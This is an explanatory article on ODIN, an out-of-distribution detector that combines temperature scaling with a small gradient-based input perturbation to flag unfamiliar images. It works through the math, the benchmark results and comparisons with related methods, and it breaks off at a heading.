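# ODIN: temperature scaling and input perturbation for detecting out-of-distribution inputs

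## Using a classifier's confidence to recognize unfamiliar inputs

ODIN, short for "Out-of-DIstribution detector for Neural networks", is a method for detecting whether an image resembles an image classifier's training data. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017) introduced it in *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* as an add-on for already trained networks. ODIN divides the classifier's outputs by a large number, called the temperature, and shifts each input slightly in the direction that raises the classifier's confidence. If the confidence is still low after both steps, ODIN treats the image as unfamiliar, and the system using the classifier can decline to answer.

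A classifier assigns every input to one of a fixed list of classes, even when the input belongs to none of them. For example, a network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small color photographs in ten classes such as airplane, bird and truck, still gives one of those ten labels to a picture of an apple, a mountain or television static. *Towards Robust Pattern Recognition* (2020), a review of the field, describes this as the closed-world assumption, under which training divides the whole space of possible inputs among the known classes, although the training examples come from only a small part of that space.

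An input is in-distribution, or familiar, if it comes from the same distribution as the training data. Any other input is unfamiliar, and is called out-of-distribution (OOD) or an outlier.

A wrong label on an outlier matters most when something acts on it. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of a self-driving car, which should rely on its other sensors when its obstacle detector is unsure, and a diagnosis network, which should hand uncertain cases to a doctor. Statisticians have long studied classifiers with such a "reject option". *Finding Competence Regions in Domain Generalization* (2023) describes the difficulty as reducing the error rate by rejecting inputs while still answering as many as possible. To choose which inputs to reject, a classifier needs a score for each input that rises or falls with how unfamiliar the input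 is.

Liang and colleagues considered it impractical to train the network on outliers instead, as an extra class called "anything else", because the possible outliers are endless. A later experiment supports their view. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a network to recognize keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the examples of "anything else". The network correctly assigned bottles and cans, which look like cups, to the extra class, but failed on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

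### Logits, softmax and the baseline detector

The last layer of a classifier with N classes produces N raw numbers, one per class, called logits. They can be positive or negative and of any size. The softmax function turns them into probabilities. If $f_i(x)$ is the logit of class i for the input x, the probability of that class is

$$S_i(x) = \frac{\exp(f_i(x))}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} \exp(f_j(x))}$$

Suppose a classifier for cats, dogs and horses gives a photograph the logits 4, 2 and 1. Their exponentials are about 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, which add up to 64.7. Dividing each by the sum gives 84.4% for cat, 11.4% for dog and 4.2% for horse. The largest probability, here 84.4%, is the softmax score, which is what people usually mean by a classifier's confidence.

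The formula depends only on the differences between logits, which causes trouble with outliers. The logits −6, −8 and −9 produce the same three probabilities as 4, 2 and 1. An image that barely resembles a cat, a dog or a horse can therefore get the same score as a good picture of a cat, provided that its cat logit exceeds the other two by the same margins. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), a study of plant-disease classifiers, identifies this competition between classes as a possible cause of inflated confidence on outliers. The exponential adds to the problem because it grows so fast that a modest change in one logit can change the score substantially. Raising the cat logit from 4 to 6 increases the score from 84.4% to 97.6%.

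Even so, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, observed that outliers tend to receive lower softmax scores than familiar inputs, and proposed using the score directly as a detector. Their method, the maximum softmax probability baseline, needs no retraining and no second network. It compares each input's softmax score with a threshold, δ, accepts inputs that score above δ as familiar, and declares the rest out-of-distribution.

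The baseline's weakness is that unfamiliar inputs often receive high scores too. Hendrycks and Gimpel themselves reported that their classifier for handwritten digits gave random noise an average confidence of 91%, and printed letters 92%. They concluded that the softmax score is misleading when read on its own as the probability that the classifier is right, and is useful only when compared with the scores of familiar inputs.

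A classifier's confidence on unfamiliar inputs can be close to its confidence on familiar ones. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, measured an average confidence of 94.9% for a CIFAR-10 network on its own test images and 80.0% on photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of its classes. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, used deliberate search to generate images that people cannot recognize as anything but that networks labeled with 99.99% confidence.

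Hein and colleagues also proved that some of this overconfidence comes from the structure of ReLU networks, the most common kind. A ReLU network divides its input space into regions and computes a linear function on each. Multiplying almost any input by a larger and larger constant eventually moves it into a region that extends to infinity. From there, the gaps between the logits grow in proportion to the constant, and the softmax score approaches 100%. The theorem does not apply directly to real images, because their pixel values have a limited range. But when the team scaled up random noise in this way and then forced the result back into the valid range, their CIFAR-10 network was more than 95% confident on 99.9% of the images.

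### Measuring how well a detector works

Any threshold involves a trade-off. Imagine 100 familiar images and 100 unfamiliar ones, each with a softmax score. A high δ rejects most of the unfamiliar images and many familiar ones with them, and a low δ accepts nearly all of both. To compare detectors fairly, researchers usually set the threshold so that 95 of the 100 familiar images pass. Suppose that this happens at δ = 0.62, and that 40 of the unfamiliar images also score above 0.62. Then:

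- FPR95, the false positive rate at this setting, is 40%. It is the share of outliers that the detector wrongly accepts, so lower is better.
- TNR95, the true negative rate, is 60%. It is the share of outliers that the detector correctly rejects, so higher is better. The two figures always add up to 100%.

"Positive" here refers to familiar images, as it does for Liang and colleagues. Some later work reverses the labels, including *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a widely used benchmark that treats outliers as the positive class. Taken literally, FPR95 then becomes a different quantity, the share of familiar images that the detector flags when it catches 95% of the outliers.

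AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not require choosing a threshold. The curve plots the share of familiar images accepted against the share of outliers accepted as the threshold δ varies. The area under it equals the share of pairs, each with one familiar and one unfamiliar image, in which the familiar image has the higher score. The 100 familiar and 100 unfamiliar images form 10,000 pairs, so if the familiar image scores higher in 9,000 of them and lower in the rest, the AUROC is 90%. A tie counts as half a pair, as *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* (2025) specifies. Scores unrelated to familiarity would give 50%, and perfect separation 100%. Swapping the positive and negative labels leaves the AUROC unchanged if the scores also change sign.

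Accuracy would be a poor substitute for either measure. If 990 of 1,000 images are familiar, a detector that accepts every image is 99% accurate but catches none of the 10 unfamiliar images.

A detector can have a fairly good AUROC and still have a high FPR95. For the CIFAR-10 network and the house numbers, Hein and colleagues found an AUROC of 85.0% and an FPR95 of 78.3%. A familiar photograph usually scored higher than a house number, but the threshold that accepted 95% of the familiar photographs also accepted more than three quarters of the house numbers. A threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images has to be low enough to include some on which the classifier is quite unsure, and many outliers score higher than those. FPR95 is therefore the more useful measure for a system that has to abstain reliably.

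By these measures, the baseline does well on some tasks and badly on others. In Hendrycks and Gimpel's experiments, its AUROC was 95% for a CIFAR-10 classifier shown photographs of scenes and 85% for the digit classifier shown printed letters, but only 61% for a program trained to label parts of speech in newspaper text and then given text from blogs. Larger image collections are also harder. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, Zhang and colleagues measured 85.2% for outliers that detectors generally find easy and 76.0% for difficult ones. Li and colleagues still count the baseline among the highly competitive detectors, although it and related scores had an average FPR95 above 60% in their tests on 14 ImageNet models.

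Li and colleagues think a better scoring formula can help only so much, because a low softmax score means that the classifier has difficulty choosing among its known classes, not that the input came from outside the training distribution. A network that separates cats from dogs may label an airplane with confidence if the airplane has some feature that distinguishes the two animals. Conversely, familiar images that show several objects get low scores because they have more than one correct label. In the team's tests, the AUROC for distinguishing such images from true outliers was only about 60%. The argument applies to every detector that uses a classifier's logits, including ODIN, but it does not establish how much a better formula could still improve them.

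### The ideas behind ODIN

Liang and colleagues built ODIN from techniques that other researchers had developed for other purposes. Two of them use the temperature, a number T that divides every logit before the softmax:

$$S_i(x;T) = \frac{\exp(f_i(x)/T)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} \exp(f_j(x)/T)}$$

At T = 1 this is the ordinary softmax, and larger values of T bring the probabilities closer together. At T = 10, the cat, dog and horse in the earlier example get 39%, 32% and 29%.

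In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) used a raised temperature to train a small network to imitate a large one, a procedure called distillation. Raising the temperature flattens the large network's probabilities, which makes the differences among its wrong answers easier for the small network to learn from. For example, the small network can learn that a certain handwritten 2 looks more like a 3 than like a 7.

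Guo and colleagues used temperature for calibration, which means making confidence match accuracy. When a classifier is calibrated, about 80 of every 100 predictions made with 80% confidence are correct. They chose T using held-out familiar data. For one 110-layer network trained on CIFAR-100, the 100-class companion to CIFAR-10, temperature scaling reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 16.5 to 1.3 percentage points without changing any predicted label.

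Calibration by temperature has since become routine. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, trace the idea to a statistical test of 1958 and note that the popular software library scikit-learn now includes it. Calibration alone does not solve the problem of outliers, because Guo and colleagues assume that the test data come from the same distribution as the training data. A fixed temperature also cannot undo the effect that Hein and colleagues proved, because dividing the logits by a constant slows the growth of the gaps between them but does not stop it.

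The third idea comes from research on adversarial examples, inputs with changes too small for a person to notice that cause a network to misclassify them. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, showed how to produce them in one step, with what they named the fast gradient sign method. Let J be the network's training cost, which is high when the network gives the correct label y a low probability, and let θ stand for the network's weights. The method computes how J changes with each input value and moves every value by the same small amount ε in whichever direction increases J:

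$$\tilde{x} = x + \varepsilon \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y))$$

ODIN takes the same kind of step in the opposite direction, to increase the network's confidence in the label it already predicts, and therefore does not need the correct label.

ODIN applies the baseline's threshold rule to a different score, which it computes at a large temperature after moving the input by a small gradient step. Liang and colleagues found that the two changes together widen the gap between the scores of familiar and unfamiliar images without retraining the network.

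## How a high temperature changes the ranking of inputs

ODIN's first step divides every logit by the temperature T. The effect on the softmax score is easiest to follow in terms of the gaps between logits. Let ŷ be the predicted class, which has the largest logit, and let $\Delta_i = f_{\hat{y}}(x) - f_i(x)$ be its lead over class i. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax formula by the exponential of the largest scaled logit gives the score as

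$$S(x;T) = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{i \neq \hat{y}} \exp(-\Delta_i/T)}$$

Each competing class adds a number between 0 and 1 to the denominator. The number is almost 1 if the class's logit is just below the highest logit, and almost 0 if it is far below.

Dividing all the logits by the same positive temperature T leaves their order unchanged, so it cannot change the predicted class. With only two classes, it cannot change the ranking of inputs either, because the score depends only on the gap between the two logits, and a larger gap gives a higher score at every T. With three or more classes, the score depends on the gaps between the largest logit and each of the others, and T determines how much each gap counts. Changing T can therefore change which of two inputs scores higher.

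Suppose a four-class network gives a familiar input the logits (10, 9, 0, 0) and an unfamiliar one the logits (4, 1, 1, 1). Their scores at four temperatures are:

| Temperature | Familiar input | Unfamiliar input |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.870 |
| 2 | 0.617 | 0.599 |
| 100 | 0.2632 | 0.2557 |
| 1000 | 0.2513 | 0.2506 |

At T = 1, any threshold that accepts the familiar input also accepts the unfamiliar one. The familiar input's gaps are 1, 10 and 10. The class with a gap of 1 adds 0.37 to the denominator, while the other two add about 0.00005 each, so increasing their gaps from 10 to 20 would barely change the score. The unfamiliar input has three gaps of 3, which add 0.05 each, or 0.15 in total. Its denominator is therefore smaller and its score higher.

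The order reverses at a temperature of about 1.85. At T = 1000, the familiar input's three competitors add 0.999, 0.990 and 0.990, and the unfamiliar input's add 0.997 each. These terms are all close to 1, and each falls short of 1 by an amount nearly proportional to its gap. Each of the familiar input's two large gaps therefore counts about ten times as much as its small one, which puts the familiar input ahead.

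Liang and colleagues show this pattern in a real pair of images. For a CIFAR-10 photograph of a dog, the logit for "cat" was close to the logit for "dog", but the logits for vehicles were much lower. For an unfamiliar image, one logit was clearly higher than the rest, which were close together.

### Expanding the score at large temperatures

To explain the effect in general, Liang and colleagues approximate the score for large T. When z is small, $\exp(-z)$ is close to $1 - z + z^2/2$. At a high temperature every $\Delta_i/T$ is small, so the approximation applies to every term in the denominator. There are N − 1 competing classes, and adding the 1 for the predicted class gives

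$$S(x;T) \approx \frac{1}{N - \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i \neq \hat{y}} \Delta_i + \frac{1}{2T^2}\sum_{i \neq \hat{y}} \Delta_i^2}$$

The two sums lead to two averages, the mean gap and the mean squared gap:

$$U_1 = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{i \neq \hat{y}} \Delta_i \qquad U_2 = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{i \neq \hat{y}} \Delta_i^2$$

With these, the approximation becomes

$$S(x;T) \approx \frac{1}{N - \frac{N-1}{T}\left(U_1 - \frac{U_2}{2T}\right)}$$

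At any given temperature, the approximate score increases with $U_1 - U_2/2T$, so both rank inputs in the same order. Liang and colleagues write that the score is proportional to this quantity divided by T, which is not strictly true because the score approaches 1/N instead of zero at high temperatures.

U₂ depends partly on U₁. Writing each gap as the mean gap plus a deviation, $\Delta_i = U_1 + (\Delta_i - U_1)$, and squaring it gives

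$$U_2 = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{i \neq \hat{y}} (\Delta_i - U_1)^2 + \frac{2U_1}{N-1}\sum_{i \neq \hat{y}} (\Delta_i - U_1) + U_1^2$$

The deviations from a mean add up to zero, so the middle term disappears. The first term is the variance of the gaps, and therefore

$$U_2 = \mathrm{Var}(\Delta) + U_1^2$$

In the example, the familiar input's gaps of 1, 10 and 10 have a mean of 7 and a variance of 18, so U₂ = 18 + 49 = 67. The unfamiliar input's gaps are all 3, which gives U₁ = 3, a variance of 0 and U₂ = 9.

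Liang and colleagues measured both averages on networks trained on CIFAR-10. U₁ tended to be larger for familiar images than for unfamiliar ones, which they attribute to the network's greater confidence on familiar images. When a familiar and an unfamiliar image had similar values of U₁, the familiar one tended to have the larger U₂, meaning its gaps varied more. They suggest this is because some of the known classes resemble one another and others do not. Dogs, for example, look more like cats than like trucks.

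U₂ makes detection harder because it offsets part of the effect of U₁. The larger U₁ of familiar images raises their scores, but their larger U₂ lowers them, since U₂ has a minus sign in the formula. Raising T reduces the effect of U₂, which is divided by 2T, and leaves U₁ unchanged. For the familiar input in the example, U₁ is 7, and the correction $U_2/2T$ falls from 0.335 at T = 100 to 0.034 at T = 1000.

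The variance is the part of U₂ that lowers the score. If all the gaps of an input grow by the same amount, its exact score rises at every temperature, even though U₂ grows too. Spreading the gaps out without changing their mean always lowers the exact score. This is because the exponential function is convex, so a gap that shrinks by 1 adds more to the denominator than a gap that grows by 1 removes. Both statements are exact, so the basic explanation does not depend on T being large.

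The expansion is accurate only at high temperatures. At T = 2, it gives the familiar input a score of 0.054, when the true score is 0.617. It also implies that the ranking of the two inputs changes at T = 7.25, when the true value is about 1.85. At T = 100, the approximate and exact scores of the familiar input agree to four decimal places.

### The limit of a very high temperature

Raising the temperature further eventually stops making a difference. Liang and colleagues state in Proposition 1 that, without input perturbation, the detection error converges to a constant as T goes to infinity. This constant depends on U₁ and on the distributions of the inputs. The detection error is the share of wrong decisions when the threshold accepts 95% of familiar inputs. With equal numbers of familiar and unfamiliar inputs, it is the average of FPR95 and the 5% of familiar inputs that are rejected.

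The proof begins with the exact score. Taking its reciprocal and subtracting it from N gives

$$N - \frac{1}{S(x;T)} = \sum_{i \neq \hat{y}} \left[1 - \exp(-\Delta_i/T)\right]$$

As T grows, T times each bracket approaches $\Delta_i$. Multiplying both sides by T therefore gives

$$T\left(N - \frac{1}{S(x;T)}\right) \to \sum_{i \neq \hat{y}} \Delta_i = (N-1)U_1$$

At any fixed T, the left side increases with the score, so a threshold on one is equivalent to a threshold on the other. In the limit of high T, the detector accepts an input when its U₁ is above a threshold. If 95% of familiar inputs have a U₁ above that threshold, FPR95 converges to the share of outliers whose U₁ is also above it. In the example, the left side at T = 1000 is about 20.9 for the familiar input and 8.99 for the unfamiliar one, close to the limits of 21 and 9.

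The limiting order has a simple description. Including the predicted class, whose gap is zero, the gaps add up to N times the top logit minus the sum of all the logits. If $\bar{f}(x)$ is the mean of all N logits, then

$$(N-1)U_1 = N\left(f_{\hat{y}}(x) - \bar{f}(x)\right)$$

At a very high temperature, ranking inputs by softmax score is the same as ranking them by the top logit minus the mean logit. For the familiar input this difference is 10 − 4.75 = 5.25, and for the unfamiliar one it is 4 − 1.75 = 2.25. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) describes a high temperature as returning the softmax score to the scale of the logits.

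The ranking at a high temperature still depends only on the gaps between logits, so no temperature can separate an input with low logits for every class from one with high logits and the same gaps. A detector that used only the top logit would separate them.

Proposition 1 shows that the error settles at some value, but not that this value is lower than the error at T = 1. Whether it is lower depends on the observed difference in U₁. If the input with logits (10, 9, 0, 0) were the outlier and the one with (4, 1, 1, 1) the familiar image, the baseline would rank them correctly and raising the temperature would reverse the order. The mathematics does not rule out a network that behaves this way on some kinds of outliers.

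### The temperatures selected in experiments

Liang and colleagues tested temperature scaling without input perturbation on three image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, one DenseNet and two versions of Wide ResNet. Higher temperatures improved detection, but the gains leveled off above about T = 100. The expansion explains why. With logit gaps of around 10, the correction from U₂ is already small at T = 100, so raising T further hardly changes the ranking.

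In the main experiments, the team chose T and the perturbation size ε together, using a sample of outliers for each test. They had ten temperatures to choose from, between 1 and 1000. They also trained networks on 80 of the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, called CIFAR-80, and used images of the other 20 classes, called CIFAR-20, as outliers. The selected temperatures were:

| Training data | Scenes and objects (five outlier sets) | Random noise (two outlier sets) | CIFAR-20 |
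|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1000 | 1000 | not tested |
| CIFAR-80 | 1000 | 1 | 1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1000 | 1 for DenseNet, 1000 for both Wide ResNets | not tested |

Over the three networks, the procedure selected T = 1000 in 55 cases and T = 1 in 11, and never a temperature in between. These selections show that a high temperature worked for all five sets of scenes and objects, whichever network and training data the team used. They do not show that 1000 is better than, for example, 500, because 1000 was the highest value available and performance had leveled off well before it. The value has become a convention, and pytorch-ood's *Source code for pytorch_ood.detector.odin*, part of a software library for detecting outliers, sets T to 1000 by default.

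In tests of CIFAR-10 networks with small patches cropped from photographs of scenes as outliers, the selected perturbation size was zero, so the whole improvement over the baseline came from the temperature. Raising T from 1 to 1000 reduced FPR95 from 39.3% to 8.7% on DenseNet, from 35.0% to 21.8% on the larger Wide ResNet and from 34.6% to 23.0% on the smaller one.

When T = 1 was selected, any improvement over the baseline came from the perturbation. For the DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100, the perturbation alone reduced FPR95 on one kind of random noise from 88.3% to 0.5%. Such results are clear exceptions to the survey's statement that temperature generally improves separation more than the perturbation does. A possible reason is that the logits for noise did not follow the pattern that makes a high temperature useful, but Liang and colleagues published their measurements of U₁ and U₂ only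 for networks trained on CIFAR-10, where T = 1000 was selected for noise as well.

Neither step helped much for CIFAR-20. At the selected settings, DenseNet's FPR95 fell only from 84.1% to 81.1%. Liang and colleagues compared the network's logits for an apple, which was a known class, with those for a red pepper, which was not. The two sets were very similar, and in both, the second and third largest logits were close to the largest. No temperature can separate familiar from unfamiliar images when both produce nearly the same gaps between logits.

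### Why calibration uses a lower temperature

A temperature of 1000 would be useless for calibration, which aims to make confidence match accuracy. Liang and colleagues' DenseNet labeled about 95% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, but at T = 1000 its softmax scores are all close to 0.1, the score each of the ten classes would get from an even split. But a detector needs only the order of the scores, so it can set its threshold at, for example, 0.1012.

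Calibration and ODIN also set T differently. *VOLTA* (Ray and Srivastava, 2026), a comparison of methods for measuring a network's uncertainty, follows the standard calibration procedure of fitting a single temperature to held-out familiar images to maximize the log-likelihood of the correct labels. The fit penalizes confidence that is too low as well as confidence that is too high, so it stops well short of flattening the probabilities completely. The 2021 survey accordingly describes calibration temperatures as much milder than ODIN's.

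Even a mild temperature can change the order of inputs, as happened in the example between T = 1 and T = 2. Calibrating a classifier may therefore also change the results of a detector that uses the same softmax scores. To avoid this, a system can compute two scores from the same logits, a calibrated one to report as confidence and one at a high temperature for detection.

Whether a temperature is high depends on the size of the logits. Ray and Srivastava use a fixed temperature of 0.1 for their uncertainty score, separate from the calibrated one. Their class scores are cosine similarities, which lie between −1 and 1, so the raw gaps are too small to produce a confident prediction. Dividing by 0.1 stretches the largest possible gap from 2 to 20. ODIN uses a high temperature because it starts from ordinary logits, whose gaps are often much larger, and compresses them. If all of a network's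 logits were multiplied by ten, the temperature would have to be ten times as high to produce the same scores.

### Rounding errors

Ordinary 32-bit numbers are precise enough to distinguish the two scores in the four-class example at T = 1000, which differ by less than 0.001. The spacing between representable values just above 0.25 is about 0.00000003, which corresponds to a difference of less than 0.0002 in U₁. Rounding could in principle erase smaller differences between scores close to 1/N.

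16-bit half precision is much coarser. Its values just above 0.25 are about 0.00024 apart, which at T = 1000 corresponds to a difference of about 1.3 in the mean gap U₁. Two inputs whose mean gaps differ by less than that can get the same score. Subtracting the mean logit from the top logit gives the limiting order without squeezing the scores together.

The documented rounding failures occur at the other end of the scale, where scores are close to 1. In 32-bit arithmetic, the score at T = 1 rounds to exactly 1 when the top logit leads every other by about 17, so an input with a lead of 20 ties with one with a lead of 40. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) found that such ties were common for a vision transformer, a newer type of image classifier. On CIFAR-10, rounding lowered the AUROC by 9% when confidence was used to separate the network's correct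 predictions from its mistakes. The paper recommends either using 64-bit numbers or dividing the logits by a temperature before the softmax.

A high temperature therefore also partly corrects for rounding. *Reliable Evaluation Protocol for Low-Precision Retrieval* (2025), which deals with ties in the ranking of search results, notes that temperature scaling makes scores less crowded at the extremes but cannot increase the number of values that 16-bit arithmetic can represent. These findings suggest that part of ODIN's benefit over the baseline could come from breaking ties among very confident predictions. The effect would be largest for networks with large logit gaps.

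### A different temperature for each input

A single temperature cannot separate two inputs with the same logits. *ATS* (adaptive temperature scaling; Krumpl, Avenhaus and colleagues, 2024) calculates a separate temperature for each input from the network's earlier layers. It is meant to give unfamiliar inputs higher temperatures than familiar ones, which flattens the unfamiliar inputs' probabilities more. The method needs no outliers or retraining. The predicted classes do not change, because all of an input's logits share one temperature.

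The calculation compares each layer's activity with its activity on the training images. For layer l, ATS averages the activations over the whole layer, counting negative values as zero. It then finds the share $F_l$ of training images with an average at or below that value, and converts it into a p-value, which is small when the layer's activity is unusually low or unusually high:

$$p_l(x) = 2\min(F_l, 1 - F_l)$$

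The temperature combines the p-values of all the layers by a standard statistical formula, Fisher's method:

$$\hat{T}(x) = -2\sum_{l} \log p_l(x)$$

A layer whose activity is exactly at the median of the training images has a p-value of 1 and adds nothing to the temperature. A layer more active than it was on 99% of those images has a p-value of 0.02 and adds 7.8. For familiar inputs, each layer adds about 2 on average, so 20 layers typically give a temperature of around 40. If two inputs both have the logits (4, 2, 1), but one gets a temperature of 40 and the other 80, their softmax scores are 0.347 and 0.340, and a threshold can separate them.

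Krumpl and colleagues tested ATS with the baseline, ODIN and several other detectors. The table gives the average FPR95, in percent, over eight sets of outliers for the CIFAR networks and six for ImageNet:

| Training data and network | Baseline | Baseline with ATS | ODIN | ODIN with ATS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | 55.5 | 14.2 | 24.4 | 16.6 |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet | 49.7 | 9.6 | 18.6 | 10.1 |
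| CIFAR-100, ResNet18 | 78.5 | 31.2 | 54.3 | 36.7 |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet | 78.4 | 25.7 | 58.7 | 24.2 |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 66.5 | 42.7 | 49.7 | 40.8 |

ATS improved ODIN in all five settings, but the plain baseline with ATS did better than ODIN with ATS in three of them. The extra computing time was about 5% to 12%, depending on the network.

Krumpl and colleagues argue that ODIN's fixed temperature, chosen using outliers, does not carry over well from one kind of outlier to another. The temperatures that Liang and colleagues selected support this for noise and for CIFAR-20, but not for the other outlier sets, for which they always chose T = 1000. The information from the earlier layers probably matters more. For the ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-100, using the calculated temperature alone as the detection score gave an FPR95 of 40.5%, lower than ODIN's 54.3%. On CIFAR-10, the same test gave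 36.7%, worse than ODIN. Combining the temperature with the logits improved on both.

The results also fit Liang and colleagues' expansion. Another detector, the maximum logit score, uses the top logit directly. Without ATS, its FPR95 on the CIFAR-100 ResNet18 was 66.6%, well below the softmax baseline's 78.5%. With ATS, the two were almost identical, at 31.15% and 31.21%. At temperatures of 40 or more, the softmax score depends mainly on the top logit minus the mean logit, so the two detectors should rank inputs almost identically as long as the mean logit varies little.

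ATS fails when the earlier layers respond to outliers much as they do to familiar images. With the CIFAR-100 ResNet18 and outliers from Places365, a collection of scene photographs, ATS raised the baseline's FPR95 from 82.3% to 87.0% and ODIN's from 86.1% to 91.9%. Krumpl and colleagues attribute this to similarities and overlaps between those photographs and the CIFAR classes. The most useful layers also depend on the outliers. Early layers worked best for house numbers, and later ones for patches cropped from scenes. On ImageNet, the early layers helped mainly with very unusual inputs, such as small gray pictures of clothing.

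Other methods also adapt the scaling to each input. *Sample-Dependent Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Improved Calibration*, by Joy, Pinto and colleagues, varies the temperature from input to input to make confidence more accurate, not to detect outliers. *AdaSCALE* (2025) scales the network's internal activations instead of its logits, by an amount that depends on how unfamiliar the input appears. *Out-of-Distribution Detection & Applications With Ablated Learned Temperature Energy* (2024), like the earlier Generalized ODIN, trains the network to produce a temperature for each input.

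## How a small change to the input widens the gap

ODIN's second step changes the image instead of the logits. Before computing the final score, it moves every input value up or down by a small amount ε, in whichever direction raises the probability of the class that the network already predicts. Liang and colleagues write the changed image as

$$\tilde{x} = x - \varepsilon\, \mathrm{sign}\left(-\nabla_x \log S_{\hat{y}}(x;T)\right)$$

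For each input value, the gradient $\nabla_x$ gives the rate at which the log-probability changes as that value increases. The sign function reduces each rate to +1 or −1 (a zero stays zero).

The two minus signs come from the conventions of network training. Training lowers a loss, and the usual loss for a classifier is the negative logarithm of the correct label's probability. The inner minus sign turns the log-probability into a loss of this kind, with the predicted class ŷ in place of the correct label. The outer minus sign makes the step reduce that loss. Because sign(−a) equals −sign(a), the two cancel:

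$$\tilde{x} = x + \varepsilon\, \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x \log S_{\hat{y}}(x;T)\right)$$

When the network's prediction is correct and T = 1, ODIN's perturbation is the exact reverse of Goodfellow and colleagues' adversarial attack, which lowers the true label's probability.

### Computing the step

A CIFAR image has 32 × 32 pixels with three color values each, or 3,072 input values. ODIN processes it as follows:

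1. The network computes the logits, and the class with the largest logit becomes ŷ.
2. ODIN divides the logits by T and takes the logarithm of the softmax probability of ŷ.
3. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients during training, works backward through the network and gives the derivative of this logarithm with respect to each of the 3,072 input values. The network's weights do not change.
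4. ODIN replaces each derivative with its sign, multiplies it by ε and adds the result to the image.
5. The network processes the changed image, and ODIN computes the softmax score at temperature T.

ODIN takes two forward passes through the network and one backward pass, while the baseline takes one forward pass. ODIN uses the changed image only for detection. If it accepts the input, the classifier labels the original image.

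The meaning of ε depends on the scale of the pixel values, so two published values of ε are comparable only if they refer to the same scale. Image files usually store each color value as a whole number from 0 to 255, which software rescales to the range from 0 to 1. On that scale, a step of 0.0014 is about a third of one brightness level, which is too small to see. Many networks then receive normalized values, which the software computes by subtracting the color channel's average and dividing by its standard deviation. If the standard deviation is 0.25, moving a normalized value by 0.0014 moves the original value by only 0.00035. pytorch-ood has an option that corrects for this by dividing the step by each channel's standard deviation, which in this example gives a step of 0.0056 on the normalized value.

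The library's default ε is 0.05, more than twelve times the largest value that Liang and colleagues tried. Its default loss is the negative of the top logit, whereas the original method uses the negative log-probability, so the step raises the top logit whatever happens to the others. After the step, the code also departs from the original by computing the softmax score without dividing by T. With the default loss, the temperature therefore has no effect on the result, because dividing a single logit by a positive constant does not change the signs of its derivatives. An experiment that relies on these defaults tests a form of input perturbation without temperature scaling.

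### How far the score rises

Let $g_j$ be the derivative of the log score with respect to input value j. If each value changes by a small amount $d_j$, the log score changes by approximately the sum of the products $g_j d_j$. ODIN sets $d_j = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g_j)$, which makes every product equal to $\varepsilon|g_j|$. Therefore

$$\log S_{\hat{y}}(\tilde{x};T) \approx \log S_{\hat{y}}(x;T) + \varepsilon \sum_j |g_j|$$

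The sum of the absolute derivatives is the 1-norm of the gradient, written $\|\nabla_x \log S_{\hat{y}}(x;T)\|_1$. If an input has three values, with derivatives 3, −2 and 0.5, the 1-norm is 5.5. With ε = 0.01, the log score rises by about 0.055, so the score grows by a little under 6%. No change that moves each value by at most ε gives a larger first-order increase.

The temperature affects the direction of the step. Differentiating the log score gives

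$$\nabla_x \log S_{\hat{y}}(x;T) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i \neq \hat{y}} S_i(x;T)\, \nabla_x \Delta_i$$

where $\Delta_i$ is again the predicted class's lead over class i. Each lead counts in proportion to the probability of the competing class. For the logits (10, 9, 0, 0), the weight of the closest competitor at T = 1 is 0.27, and the other two have weights of about 0.00003. The step then works almost entirely on the lead over the closest competitor. At T = 1000, all three weights are about 0.25, and the step tries to increase all the leads at once.

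With N classes and a high temperature, every weight is close to 1/N, which gives

$$\nabla_x \log S_{\hat{y}}(x;T) \approx \frac{N-1}{NT}\,\nabla_x U_1$$

The factor in front is positive, so it does not affect the gradient's signs. At a high temperature, ODIN's step therefore increases U₁, the mean gap between the top logit and the others, by about $\varepsilon\|\nabla_x U_1\|_1$.

Suppose a familiar and an unfamiliar image both have U₁ = 3. A very high temperature alone cannot separate them. But suppose also that the 1-norm of U₁'s gradient is 2000 for the familiar image and 600 for the unfamiliar one. With ε = 0.0014, the step has these effects:

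| Image | U₁ before | Gradient norm | Increase | U₁ after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 3 | 2000 | 2.8 | 5.8 |
| Unfamiliar | 3 | 600 | 0.84 | 3.84 |

Averaged over the 3,072 input values, the norms give a derivative size of only 0.65 for the familiar image and 0.20 for the unfamiliar one. The small changes to the input values add up because each one raises U₁. With ten classes and T = 1000, both images start with a softmax score of about 0.10027. The familiar image's score rises to about 0.10052 and the unfamiliar image's to 0.10035, so a threshold can separate them.

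The method depends on familiar images having larger gradient norms than unfamiliar ones. If the unfamiliar image had the larger norm, the same step would give it the higher score.

### The evidence on gradient size

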